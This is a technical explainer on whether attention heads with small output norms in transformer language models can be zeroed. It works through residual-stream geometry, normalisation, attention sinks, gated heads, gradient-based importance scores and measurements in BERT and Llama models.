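# Attention head output norm as a measure of contribution, and when small-output heads can be zeroed

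## What an attention head writes, and the assumption about small outputs

An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between positions in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. For each position in a text, a head produces a vector. The model multiplies that vector by a matrix and adds the result to a running total, which it uses to predict the next piece of text. The head output norm is the length of the head's vector. A short vector suggests that the head contributes little on that text, and that setting the vector to zero would barely change the model's predictions.

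Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers, so it matters how many are idle at any moment. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. Across fourteen models, they could zero about 12% of heads on average and keep accuracy on a standard exam within 1% of the baseline, when they chose the heads using the best of several scores for each model. Zeroing a head may work in some cases and not others, depending on how its vector affects the rest of the model.

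### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which contains the heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Each block computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

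Since every step is an addition, the final scores also split into a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full. Removing a head subtracts its term, but it can also change the terms from later blocks, because those blocks compute their terms from a stream that includes the head's output.

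There is one more operation on the path. Before each block, most current models normalise the stream, often with a formula called RMSNorm:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{|x|}\sqrt{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in the stream and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. Dividing by $|x|$ discards the stream's length. As *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out, this amounts to projecting the stream onto a unit sphere, so a block's input depends only on the stream's direction. The effect of adding a vector therefore depends on how far it turns the stream. A vector of length 1, added at a right angle, turns a stream of length 100 by about half a degree and a stream of length 2 by about 27 degrees.

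### From value vectors to a head's contribution

Each head has its own learned matrices. With one of them it converts the normalised stream at every position $j$ into a value vector $v_j$. With two others it computes queries and keys, whose dot products, after a softmax, give the attention weights $a_{ij}$: how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The weights are never negative, and for each $i$ they sum to one. The head output at position $i$ is the weighted average

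$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The head output norm is the Euclidean length of $z_i$, usually averaged over all the positions of an input.

A head output often has only 64 or 128 coordinates, far fewer than the stream, so the model cannot add it directly. It first joins the outputs of all the heads in the block end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can cut $W_O$ into slices, one per head, and get exactly the same answer as a sum:

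$$\text{attention block output at } i = \sum_h z_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Each term in that sum is a head contribution, the vector that one head adds to its block's output. Papers use different names for $z_i$. Elhage and colleagues call it the "result vector" and reserve "output" for the vector after the projection, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it the "head output".

Zeroing a head's output has the same effect before or after the projection $W_O$, because a zero vector times any matrix is zero. But where the output is measured does affect which heads look small. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured before the projection because $W_O$ mixes all the heads into one shared space, where contributions can cancel. For example, if one head contributes (2, 1) and its neighbour contributes (−2, −1), neither vector is short, but together they add nothing to the residual stream, so removing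 both does less damage than removing one.

Four of the fourteen models in their test belong to the OLMo 2 family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, describes an attention block that takes the stream as input without normalising it, then applies RMSNorm to the block's output before adding it to the stream. If every contribution in such a block shrank a hundredfold, RMSNorm would rescale their sum to the same vector. The absolute length of a head's contribution therefore means very little in these models unless it is compared with the rest of the block.

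### Three ways for an output to be small

A weighted average can come out short for quite different reasons. The table gives three made-up heads with two-dimensional value vectors.

| Reason | Attention weights | Value vectors | Head output | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all attention on one token with a tiny value vector | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | (0.1, 0), (3, 4), (4, −3) | (0.168, 0.01) | 0.17 |
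| Small value vectors everywhere | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.1, 0), (0, 0.2), (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.01, 0.13) | 0.13 |
| Large value vectors that cancel | 0.51, 0.49 | (3, 4), (−3, −4) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 |

The heads' output norms are nearly equal, but they would differ greatly if the attention weights changed. If the head with the tiny value vector attended only to its second token, its output would be (3, 4), with length 5. The cancelling head's output would reach length 4 if its weights shifted to just 0.9 and 0.1. The head with small value vectors everywhere can never exceed 0.2 on these tokens, because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. A head with a small output norm on one input may therefore have a larger one on another.

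Attention heads often attend heavily to tokens with tiny value vectors. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a disproportionate share of attention although it carries little meaning. One widely discussed explanation, reviewed in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that the softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Many sinks also have unusually small value vectors, a pattern known as a value drain. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both in Llama-3.1-8B with the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The marker that opens the text drew much of the attention in many heads, while its value vectors (measured after the output projection) were on average far shorter than those of the other tokens. Consistent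 with this, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head caused only a negligible drop in performance.

Not every sink has a small value vector, though. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, and found both kinds of sink in a single model. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while others had ordinary value vectors, and the heads attending to those added much the same sizeable vector at every position. Attention weights alone don't distinguish the two kinds, so a head that looks idle on an attention map may be adding a sizeable vector to the residual stream.

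Once the output's length is known as well, the ambiguity mostly goes away. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on one token and its output is no longer than $\delta$. Fesser and colleagues prove that the token's value vector $v_s$ must then satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the head's longest value vector. For the sink head in the table, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, $\delta$ is 0.17 and $V_{\max}$ is 5, which gives a ceiling of about 0.28 (the true length is 0.1). With attention that concentrated, cancellation cannot be what keeps the output small. They also trained a single head on an artificial task that required a zero output for some random vectors and a copy of the input for the rest. In every run they tested, training arrived at a sink with a near-zero value vector and not at cancellation. That is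 suggestive about what training prefers, but a one-head toy is a long way from a language model.

### The assumption and its two claims

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it a "key assumption" that when a head's outputs are small, "its contribution to the residual stream will be minimal", and that such heads can be zeroed "with little to no accuracy drop". That sentence contains two claims:

- (a) A small head output means a small contribution to the residual stream.
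- (b) A small contribution can be removed at little cost in accuracy.

Claim (a) concerns the output projection and the scale of the residual stream. One can check it without giving the model a task, either by calculating how much a head's slice of $W_O$ can stretch a vector, or by measuring vector lengths before and after the projection and comparing them with the length of the stream. The claim fails if the slice greatly lengthens vectors in the directions the head's outputs point.

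Claim (b) concerns everything downstream, and it can fail even where (a) holds. A later block may respond strongly to a small change in the residual stream in a particular direction. Small outputs can also add up: a hundred contributions of length 0.1 have a combined length of 1 if they are at right angles to one another, and 10 if they all point the same way. Bounds and gradients give partial guidance, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concede that the non-linearity of these models makes it difficult to know in advance whether zeroing small-output heads is safe. Finding out requires removing the heads and observing the effect.

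A benchmark run that zeroes small-output heads tests both claims together. If accuracy holds, the two claims combined were good enough for that benchmark, but if it falls, the run alone doesn't show which claim was wrong. Neither claim implies that a head with a large output must be important.

### Zeroing heads and scoring answers

Zero ablation means setting a head's output to zero during a forward pass (one run of the model over an input) and measuring what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the method to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), who applied it to the 144 heads of the language model BERT. They argue for intervening on heads because observing attention had proved a poor guide. They cite findings that attention patterns could be changed drastically without changing a model's predictions, and that some heads with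 high attention weights could be removed with negligible loss of performance.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed many heads at once and chose them separately for each input. In their code, the model computes each head's output, averages its norm over the positions, and compares a score based on that average with a threshold. If the score is too low, the code replaces the head's output with zeros at every position, and the forward pass continues. Zeroing a small output makes only a small change to it, because the distance from the output to zero is its norm. Some researchers instead replace a head's output with its average over a dataset.

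Their main measure of damage was accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluation software computes the log-likelihood of each option given that prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. This takes one forward pass, and the model doesn't write an answer. The probabilities come from the stream at the last position.

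So the answer depends directly on only the last position, while the average norm covers all of them. The MMLU prompts in this test include five solved examples and run to about 3,000 tokens. A head with outputs of length 0.1 at 2,999 positions and length 5 at the last would average just over 0.10. That average would make the head look inactive, but zeroing it would remove a large vector at the position the model's answer comes from. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried the norm at the last position as a separate score for this reason.

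Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If zeroing cuts the probability of the right option from 0.70 to 0.35 and no other option rises above 0.30, the question still counts as correct. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. A drop of one percentage point on MMLU, about 140 questions, could mean that 140 answers became wrong, or that 500 became wrong and 360 became right. Zeroing can do more harm when the model writes out an answer, because each token it produces becomes input for the next. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that wrongly zeroing a single head could ruin the rest of a generated sequence, but they left testing this to later work.

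## What the mathematics guarantees about a small head output

The assumption that heads with small outputs can be safely zeroed depends on several steps, from a head's output to its contribution, then to the residual stream, the loss and the model's answer. Each step has a formula, but only some of these formulas provide guarantees.

### From output length to contribution length

A head's contribution is $c = zW$, where $z$ is the head output and $W$ is the head's slice of the output projection. In Llama-3.1-8B, $z$ has 128 coordinates and $c$ has 4,096. The matrix $W$ stretches some directions more than others, and its smallest and largest singular values, $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, are the extremes of that stretching:

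$$\sigma_{\min}\|z\| \;\le\; \|c\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\|z\|$$

The same bounds hold for lengths averaged over positions. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is 2, an output of length 0.1 can't make a contribution longer than 0.2. For a single head, then, a small output guarantees a small contribution as long as $\sigma_{\max}$ is not large.

Ranking heads is harder because each head has its own slice. Suppose one head's output has length 0.5 and its slice doubles it, giving a contribution of length 1. Another head's output has length 1, but it points in a direction that its slice shrinks, giving a contribution of length 0.3. The second head has the larger output but the smaller contribution. Ranking two heads by output norm is only certain to match their ranking by contribution if the shorter output's length times its slice's largest singular value is less than the longer output's length times its slice's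 smallest singular value.

A model's behaviour does not determine the length of its head outputs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that a head's value matrix and its output slice can be merged into a single matrix, their product. Multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the slice by 10 would therefore make the head's outputs ten times longer but leave its contributions and the model's predictions unchanged. (If several heads share a value matrix, all their slices need to be divided.) Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages such uneven scaling between the two matrices. That may be part of the reason Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove similar shares of heads whether they measured the norm before or after the projection.

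### Removing several heads at once

Zeroing a set $S$ of heads in one layer subtracts the sum of their contributions from the attention block's output. By the triangle inequality, the change is never longer than the individual lengths added together:

$$\Big\|\sum_{h \in S} c_h\Big\| \;\le\; \sum_{h \in S}\|c_h\|$$

This guarantee is often loose. For $k$ contributions of equal length $a$ whose pairwise cosines average $\rho$, the exact length of the change is $a\sqrt{k(1+(k-1)\rho)}$. The table shows this length for four heads, about 12% of a 32-head layer, when each contribution has length 0.1.

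| Directions of the four contributions | Average cosine | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0.40 |
| All at right angles | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two opposite pairs | −1/3 | 0 |

Whether a head is safe to remove can therefore depend on which other heads are removed with it. Slight alignment between their contributions also matters more as the number of heads grows. Thirty-two contributions of length 0.1 sum to a vector of length 0.57 if they are all at right angles to each other, but 0.90 if their average pairwise cosine is 0.05.

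The inequality covers a single layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed heads throughout the model in one forward pass, so a head in layer 20 received a stream that removals in earlier layers had already changed. Its attention weights, value vectors and score could all differ from those in the intact model. A bound on the change in the final stream would have to multiply the size of each removed output by the most that later layers could amplify it. If each of 20 later layers could enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.5, that multiplier would be about 3,300, and the bound would be valid but too loose to be useful in practice.

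### Comparing the contribution with the stream

In most current models, the MLP after an attention block receives the stream through a normalisation that discards its length. Let $x$ be the stream after the attention block adds its output. Zeroing a head with contribution $c$ changes $x$ to $x - c$, and the only difference that reaches the MLP is the angle $\theta$ between these two vectors.

A short geometric argument limits that angle. The distance from $x$ to the line through the origin and $x - c$ is $\|x\|\sin\theta$. The point $x - c$ lies on that line, and its distance from $x$ is $\|c\|$, which can't be less than the shortest distance. So whenever the contribution is shorter than the stream, $\theta$ is below 90 degrees and

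$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\|c\|}{\|x\|}$$

At a ratio of 0.01, the stream's direction can turn by at most 0.6 degrees. The limit is 5.7 degrees at a ratio of 0.1 and 30 degrees at 0.5. RMSNorm rescales a 4,096-dimensional stream to length 64, so at a ratio of 0.01 the MLP's input moves by at most about 0.64 before the learned scale $\gamma$ is applied. $\gamma$ can enlarge this difference because it multiplies the change in each coordinate by that coordinate's scale, so a change is five times as large with a scale of 5 as with a scale of 1.

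A head output that points in the same direction as the residual stream changes only the stream's length, so removing it leaves the next block's normalized input the same. Removing it still has some effect, because later blocks' outputs change the direction of a shorter stream more.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, apply this reasoning to whole blocks. They compare the length of each block's output with the length of the stream and compute the cosine between the two. They interpret a positive cosine as the block strengthening features already in the stream, a negative cosine as erasing them, and a cosine near zero as adding something new. They warn that this interpretation may not fully apply to real models, which probably store many features in overlapping directions.

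They also explain why later layers should turn the stream less. At the start of training, every block's output has the same expected length because every block normalises its input, but the stream grows as the outputs accumulate. For example, if the stream starts at length 1 and each block adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it, the first block turns it by 45 degrees. After 63 blocks the stream has length 8, so the 64th, the last in a 32-layer model, turns it by only 7 degrees. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights in later layers, but weight decay discourages that, and the stream does grow with depth in the trained models they measured.

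Some models normalise the stream in separate groups of coordinates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six open models, describes a "grouped RMSNorm" with up to four groups. If each group is divided by its own length, a head's contribution should be compared with the stream within each group. A contribution of length 1 is only 0.01 of a stream of length 100, but if it falls entirely in a group where the stream has length 5, the ratio in that group is 0.2.

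### Which directions affect the loss

Two contributions of the same length can turn the stream by the same angle and have very different effects on the prediction. The loss on a piece of text measures how little probability the model gave to the correct next token (it is the negative logarithm of that probability). Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after the attention block at position $i$. This vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. To first order, removing the contributions $c_i$ changes the loss by

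$$\Delta L \;\approx\; -\sum_i c_i \cdot g_i \;=\; -\sum_i \|c_i\|\,\|g_i\|\cos\varphi_i$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between contribution and gradient. This assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant while the contribution shrinks to zero, which is a safer assumption for a small contribution than for a large one.

All heads in a layer add to the same sum, so at a given position they share the same gradient, and their effects differ only through the length and direction of their contributions. Ranking heads by contribution norm ignores direction. Suppose the gradient has length 1. Removing a contribution of length 0.2 that points exactly against the gradient raises the loss by 0.2. Removing a contribution of length 1 whose cosine with the gradient is −0.05 raises the loss by only 0.05, a quarter as much, although the contribution is five times as long.

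The mismatch can be much bigger. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so a contribution fully aligned with the gradient can have the same first-order effect as one 64 times longer that points in a random direction. However, a head whose output has 128 coordinates can only add vectors from a 128-dimensional subspace of the stream. A random gradient has only about 18% of its length inside that subspace ($\sqrt{128/4096} \approx 0.18$), which reduces the factor from 64 to about 11. Trained heads and real gradients are not random, so these figures illustrate how wrong a ranking by norm could be and don't estimate its typical error.

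The gradient also varies between layers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* explains that small embeddings can cause large gradients in early layers because the derivative of a normalisation is inversely proportional to the length of its input. A contribution of a given length therefore tends to matter more where the stream is short, which is another form of the angle bound.

The gradient also varies between positions. On a multiple-choice question, it is exactly zero in the final layer at every position except the last, because no later attention block carries information from the other positions to the last one. A head in that layer could have large outputs at every earlier position, and so a high average norm, without affecting the answer.

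Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adjust for differences between layers by dividing a head's average output norm by the mean for all heads in its layer. This relative head output norm removes any scale the whole layer shares, but it also removes information about how much the layer matters. A head with a tenth of its layer's average output norm scores 0.1 whether its block turns the residual stream by 20 degrees or by 1 degree.

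### Multiplying the output by the gradient

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the gradient to score heads directly. They multiply each head's contribution by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is removed. A head's importance is the average, over many texts $x$, of how sharply the loss responds to a small change in that variable. The chain rule turns this into the first-order loss change with its sign removed:

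$$I_h \;=\; \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big|\sum_i c_i \cdot g_i\Big|$$

This score is the same whether measured before or after the output projection. The gradient with respect to the head output $z$ is $gW^\top$, where $W$ is the head's slice of the output projection, and $z \cdot (gW^\top)$ equals $(zW) \cdot g$, which is $c \cdot g$. Multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing $W$ by 10 leaves the score unchanged.

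Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it large positive and negative values from different texts cancel out. In a fully trained model, the cancellation should be almost complete. Changing $\xi_h$ is equivalent to rescaling the head's slice of the output projection, so at a minimum of the average training loss it has no first-order effect on that loss. The signed average would therefore be close to zero for every head, including the most important ones. The average damage from zeroing a head would then come from second-order terms, which grow with the square of the contribution's length. This gives some support to the norm, since halving a contribution without changing its direction would cut the damage to a quarter. But the second-order terms also depend on direction, and a real model may stop training well short of a minimum.

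The gradient score requires a forward pass and a backward pass for each text, while the output norm requires only the forward pass. Computing the loss for the gradient score also requires the correct answer, so researchers can use the score to rank heads in advance on a labeled dataset, but not to choose heads for a question without a known answer.

A recent test supports the score outside language models. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, trained a transformer with 48 heads on each of 40 tabular datasets. They then removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads, starting with the lowest scores, starting with the highest, or at random. Across the resulting 160 comparisons, removing the lowest-scored heads first preserved performance best in 116, random removal in 33, and removing the highest-scored heads first in 11. They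 didn't try removing heads in order of output norm, so the experiment doesn't show whether using the gradient improves on output norm alone.

### From a change in loss to a change in accuracy

The loss can rise without changing a multiple-choice answer, which changes only if another option's score, or logit, overtakes the top option's. The margin is the top option's logit minus the runner-up's. If the margin is greater than $2\delta$ and no logit moves by more than $\delta$, the answer stays the same.

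Zeroing heads can raise the loss substantially without changing the answer. Suppose the correct option has a logit of 4 and the others have 2, 1 and 1, and zeroing some heads lowers the correct option's logit by 1 and raises the runner-up's by 0.8. The margin falls from 2 to 0.2, so the answer is still correct. But the probability of the correct option, computed over only these four options, drops from 0.81 to 0.48, and the loss rises from 0.21 to 0.74. When two options are nearly tied, zeroing heads can instead change the answer while barely affecting the loss, since a shift of 0.03 is enough to reverse a margin of 0.02.

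A model with wide margins on a benchmark can lose more heads before its accuracy drops, so the share of heads that look inactive depends partly on the questions and their format. For example, a head might raise the logits of A, B, C and D equally because the prompt calls for a letter. Removing it could greatly increase the loss over the whole vocabulary without changing which of those letters has the highest logit.

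### Models that normalise the attention block's output

The argument so far assumes that the stream receives the heads' contributions as they are. In OLMo 2, which normalises the sum $a$ of the contributions at a position before adding it, the stream instead changes from $x$ to

$$x + \text{RMSNorm}(a)$$

Removing a head with contribution $c$ turns the added vector by an angle whose sine is at most $\|c\|/\|a\|$, if $c$ is shorter than $a$. It also multiplies what every remaining head adds by $\|a\|/\|a-c\|$. For example, if two heads contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1), removing the second increases what the first adds by about 5%.

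This can make a head with a small output very important if the larger contributions cancel. For example, three heads might contribute (5, 0), (−4.9, 0) and (0, 0.3), with outputs of the same lengths as their contributions. The third head's output norm is only 9% of the layer's average, but the contributions add up to (0.1, 0.3), so this head largely determines the direction of the update. Removing it turns the update by 72 degrees. Such extreme cases can't be typical of the heads selected for their small norms, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero a larger share of heads in the three fine-tuned OLMo 2 models than in any other model they tested.

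OLMo 2 also complicates averaging norms over positions. Its attention block doesn't normalise its input, so a token's value vectors grow in proportion to the length of its stream vector. (The attention weights don't grow in the same way, because the block normalises queries and keys.) Positions that attend to tokens with long stream vectors have longer head outputs and count for more in the average, even though RMSNorm removes the extra length before the block's output is added to the stream. Dividing by the layer's mean doesn't correct this, because the norms have already been averaged over positions.

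According to *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024), Gemma 2 combines the two arrangements, normalising both before and after its attention and MLP blocks. Removing a head from Gemma 2 also rescales the other heads' outputs, but the norm of the residual stream does not affect the value vectors.

Qiu and colleagues tried a more drastic version in an experimental model, applying RMSNorm to each head's output separately before the output projection. This reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.85. It would also make the norm useless for choosing heads, because every 128-coordinate output would have length 11.3 before any learned scaling, whether or not the output contains anything relevant.

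### Models with gated heads

The main proposal of Qiu and colleagues is a gate between a head's weighted average and the output projection. The model computes the gate from the normalised stream at the current position, using a sigmoid function, which gives values between 0 and 1. The contribution becomes

$$c = (g \odot z)\,W$$

where $g$ is now the gate. It can be a single number for the whole head or a separate number for each coordinate.

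A norm measured before the gate can be misleading. An output of length 5 with a gate of 0.02 reaches the projection with length 0.1, while an output of length 0.5 with a gate of 0.9 reaches it with length 0.45. When each coordinate has its own gate, the average gate value isn't enough to correct the norm. Gates of 0.02 and 0.9 reduce the output (5, 0.1) to length 0.13, but the same gates in the opposite order give it length 4.5.

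Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. In the ungated model, 46.7% of attention went to the first token. The table shows this share for each type of gate.

| Type of gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head and coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
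| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

Attention to the first token nearly disappeared only when each head could close its own gate in response to the input. This fits the idea that heads use sinks to keep their outputs small when they have nothing to add. According to Fesser and colleagues, a gate lets a head do approximately nothing without sending its attention to a token with an empty value. A gated head may therefore contribute almost nothing despite having an ordinary attention pattern and a large output norm before the gate, so neither its first-token attention score nor its pre-gate norm can be used to detect that it is inactive.

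Measuring the norm after the gate solves this problem. The code that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published computes the norm directly from the attention weights and value vectors, which was correct for the fourteen ungated models they tested but would need changing for a gated one. Zeroing the output before the gate would still remove the head, because the gate would only multiply that zero.

This matters for models already in use. Qiu and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that the Qwen3-Next models use the gate they found most effective. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a sigmoid gate on every coordinate of the head outputs, just before the output projection. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one gate per head, so the correct length is the ungated contribution's length times the gate value.

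Some gates can enlarge a head's output as well as shrink it. The 36B-A4B model in the K2-Horizon family replaces the sigmoid with a softplus function, $\ln(1+e^u)$, which has no upper limit. At $u = 3$ it is about 3.05, enough to increase an output's length from 0.3 to about 0.9. In that model, a norm taken before the gate can therefore understate or overstate how active a head is.

A gate can also sit inside the attention weights. Some models add a learned constant $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, so that a head's weights can sum to less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is exactly the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by a sigmoid gate. If $Z$ is the usual denominator, each weight shrinks by the factor

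$$\frac{Z}{Z + e^b} = \sigma(\ln Z - b)$$

where $\sigma$ here is the sigmoid function. With $\ln Z = 2$ and $b = 4$, the weights sum to 0.12. A norm computed from these weights already includes the gate and needs no correction.

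## Measurements of head outputs in trained models

Researchers can find out which head outputs have small norms, and why, by running a trained model on ordinary text and recording its vectors, without removing any part of the model.

### Attention weight times vector length

Early studies of attention treated the weight on a token as a measure of how much that token contributed. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, objected that the weight is only one factor in a product. They rewrote a head's contribution at position $i$ as

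$$c_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the block's input at position $j$, $W_V$ and $b_V$ are the head's value matrix and bias, and $W_O$ is the head's slice of the output projection. $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after the output projection. They scored each token by $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, the length of the vector the token adds to the sum.

They measured the length of $f(x)$ in the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia passages that averaged 122 tokens. The standard deviation within a head was on average 22% of the mean. In one head in layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal attention could differ thirteenfold in the size of what they added.

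The mismatch between attention weight and vector length was largest for the markers in BERT's input format. A classification marker opens each passage, and a separator marker follows each of its two paragraphs. These markers received very large attention weights, as did commas and periods, but their vectors were so short that they contributed little. The table gives the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its $f(x)$.

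| Token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator marker | −0.69 |
| Classification marker | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads attend to the separator as a way of doing nothing when the text contains nothing relevant to them. The short vectors support that explanation. They also closely resemble the value drains of current models, although BERT has a different design and predates the term "attention sink", which appeared in 2023.

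Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its $f(x)$, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore seems to discount common words through their value vectors, an effect that attention maps don't show.

This method compares tokens within a head, and it doesn't carry over directly to comparing heads, because long token vectors can cancel.

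### BERT's attention output next to its input

A head's contribution also has to be compared with the vector it is added to. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the calculation to the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, and to the normalisation that follows in BERT. It split the resulting vector at each position into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself. The mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths. The table shows its average in BERT-base and in RoBERTa-base, a related model.

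| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Also the normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A ratio of 22.3% means that the part from other positions is about 0.29 times as long as the part from the position itself. If the twelve heads in a BERT layer contributed equally to the part from other positions, and at right angles to one another, each head's contribution would be about 0.08 times as long as the part from the position itself. Small contributions would then be normal for BERT's heads.

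Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons for the small attention output. First, the value and output matrices together shrink a typical input to an estimated 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Second, much of the heads' attention weight goes to tokens with short vectors. In BERT-tiny, the matrices instead lengthen a typical input by a factor of 1.86, and the mixing ratio is 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large.

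They suggest that this may explain why Michel and colleagues, among others, could discard many attention patterns with little loss in performance. They removed no heads, so this is a conjecture. At masked positions, where BERT has to fill in a missing word, the ratio in the middle and later layers was 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall. A norm averaged over all positions would therefore understate how much attention adds where the prediction depends on context.

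BERT normalises the residual stream after every block, which resets the stream's norm. Most current models normalise only the copy that enters each block, so the stream's norm can grow, and BERT's ratios may not apply to them.

### How sinks shrink outputs in current models

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured stream vectors, keys and values in Llama-3-8B. From about the second layer onwards, the first token had a much longer stream vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. This is possible because the model normalises the stream vector before computing keys and values from it.

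Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, mostly MLPs, add extreme values to a few coordinates of the first token's stream vector. Nearly any token triggers this when it comes first, including 99.77% of the vocabulary in Llama-3-8B. The first position can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Most later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so the extreme values remain until blocks near the end of the model cancel them.

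Normalisation then removes most of what distinguishes one first token from another. Suppose a stream vector has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1. RMSNorm reduces the large coordinate to about 63.9 and each of the others to about 0.06. If all 4,096 coordinates were of size 1, RMSNorm would leave them unchanged. The attention block therefore receives almost the same sparse vector whatever the first token was.

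The first token's input is nearly constant, so its key in each head is nearly constant too. In many heads, the queries from other positions point in much the same direction as this key. Gu and colleagues found that the cosine between them was high enough to outweigh the key's short length in the dot product. Sun and colleagues worked out the algebra for keys and did not measure value vectors, but the same algebra applies to values. The first token's value vector is close to a fixed combination of a few rows of the value matrix. Training could make that combination short without much effect on the values of ordinary tokens, which draw on all the rows.

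If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the rest of the head's output follows a simple formula, which *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* derives:

$$z_i \;\approx\; (1 - a_{i,1})\,\tilde z_i$$

Here $a_{i,1}$ is the attention weight on the first token (the sink weight), and $\tilde z_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. If $\tilde z_i$ has length 5, the output has length 0.5 when the sink weight is 0.9 and length 4 when it is 0.2. The sink weight therefore gates the head's output at each position.

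The paper scores heads by the average of $1 - a_{i,1}$. On 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, many heads in the GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen families scored low, and the imbalance between heads grew with model size. But the score leaves out the length of $\tilde z_i$. Two heads with a sink weight of 0.9 get the same score even if $\tilde z_i$ has length 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second, which makes the first head's output ten times as long.

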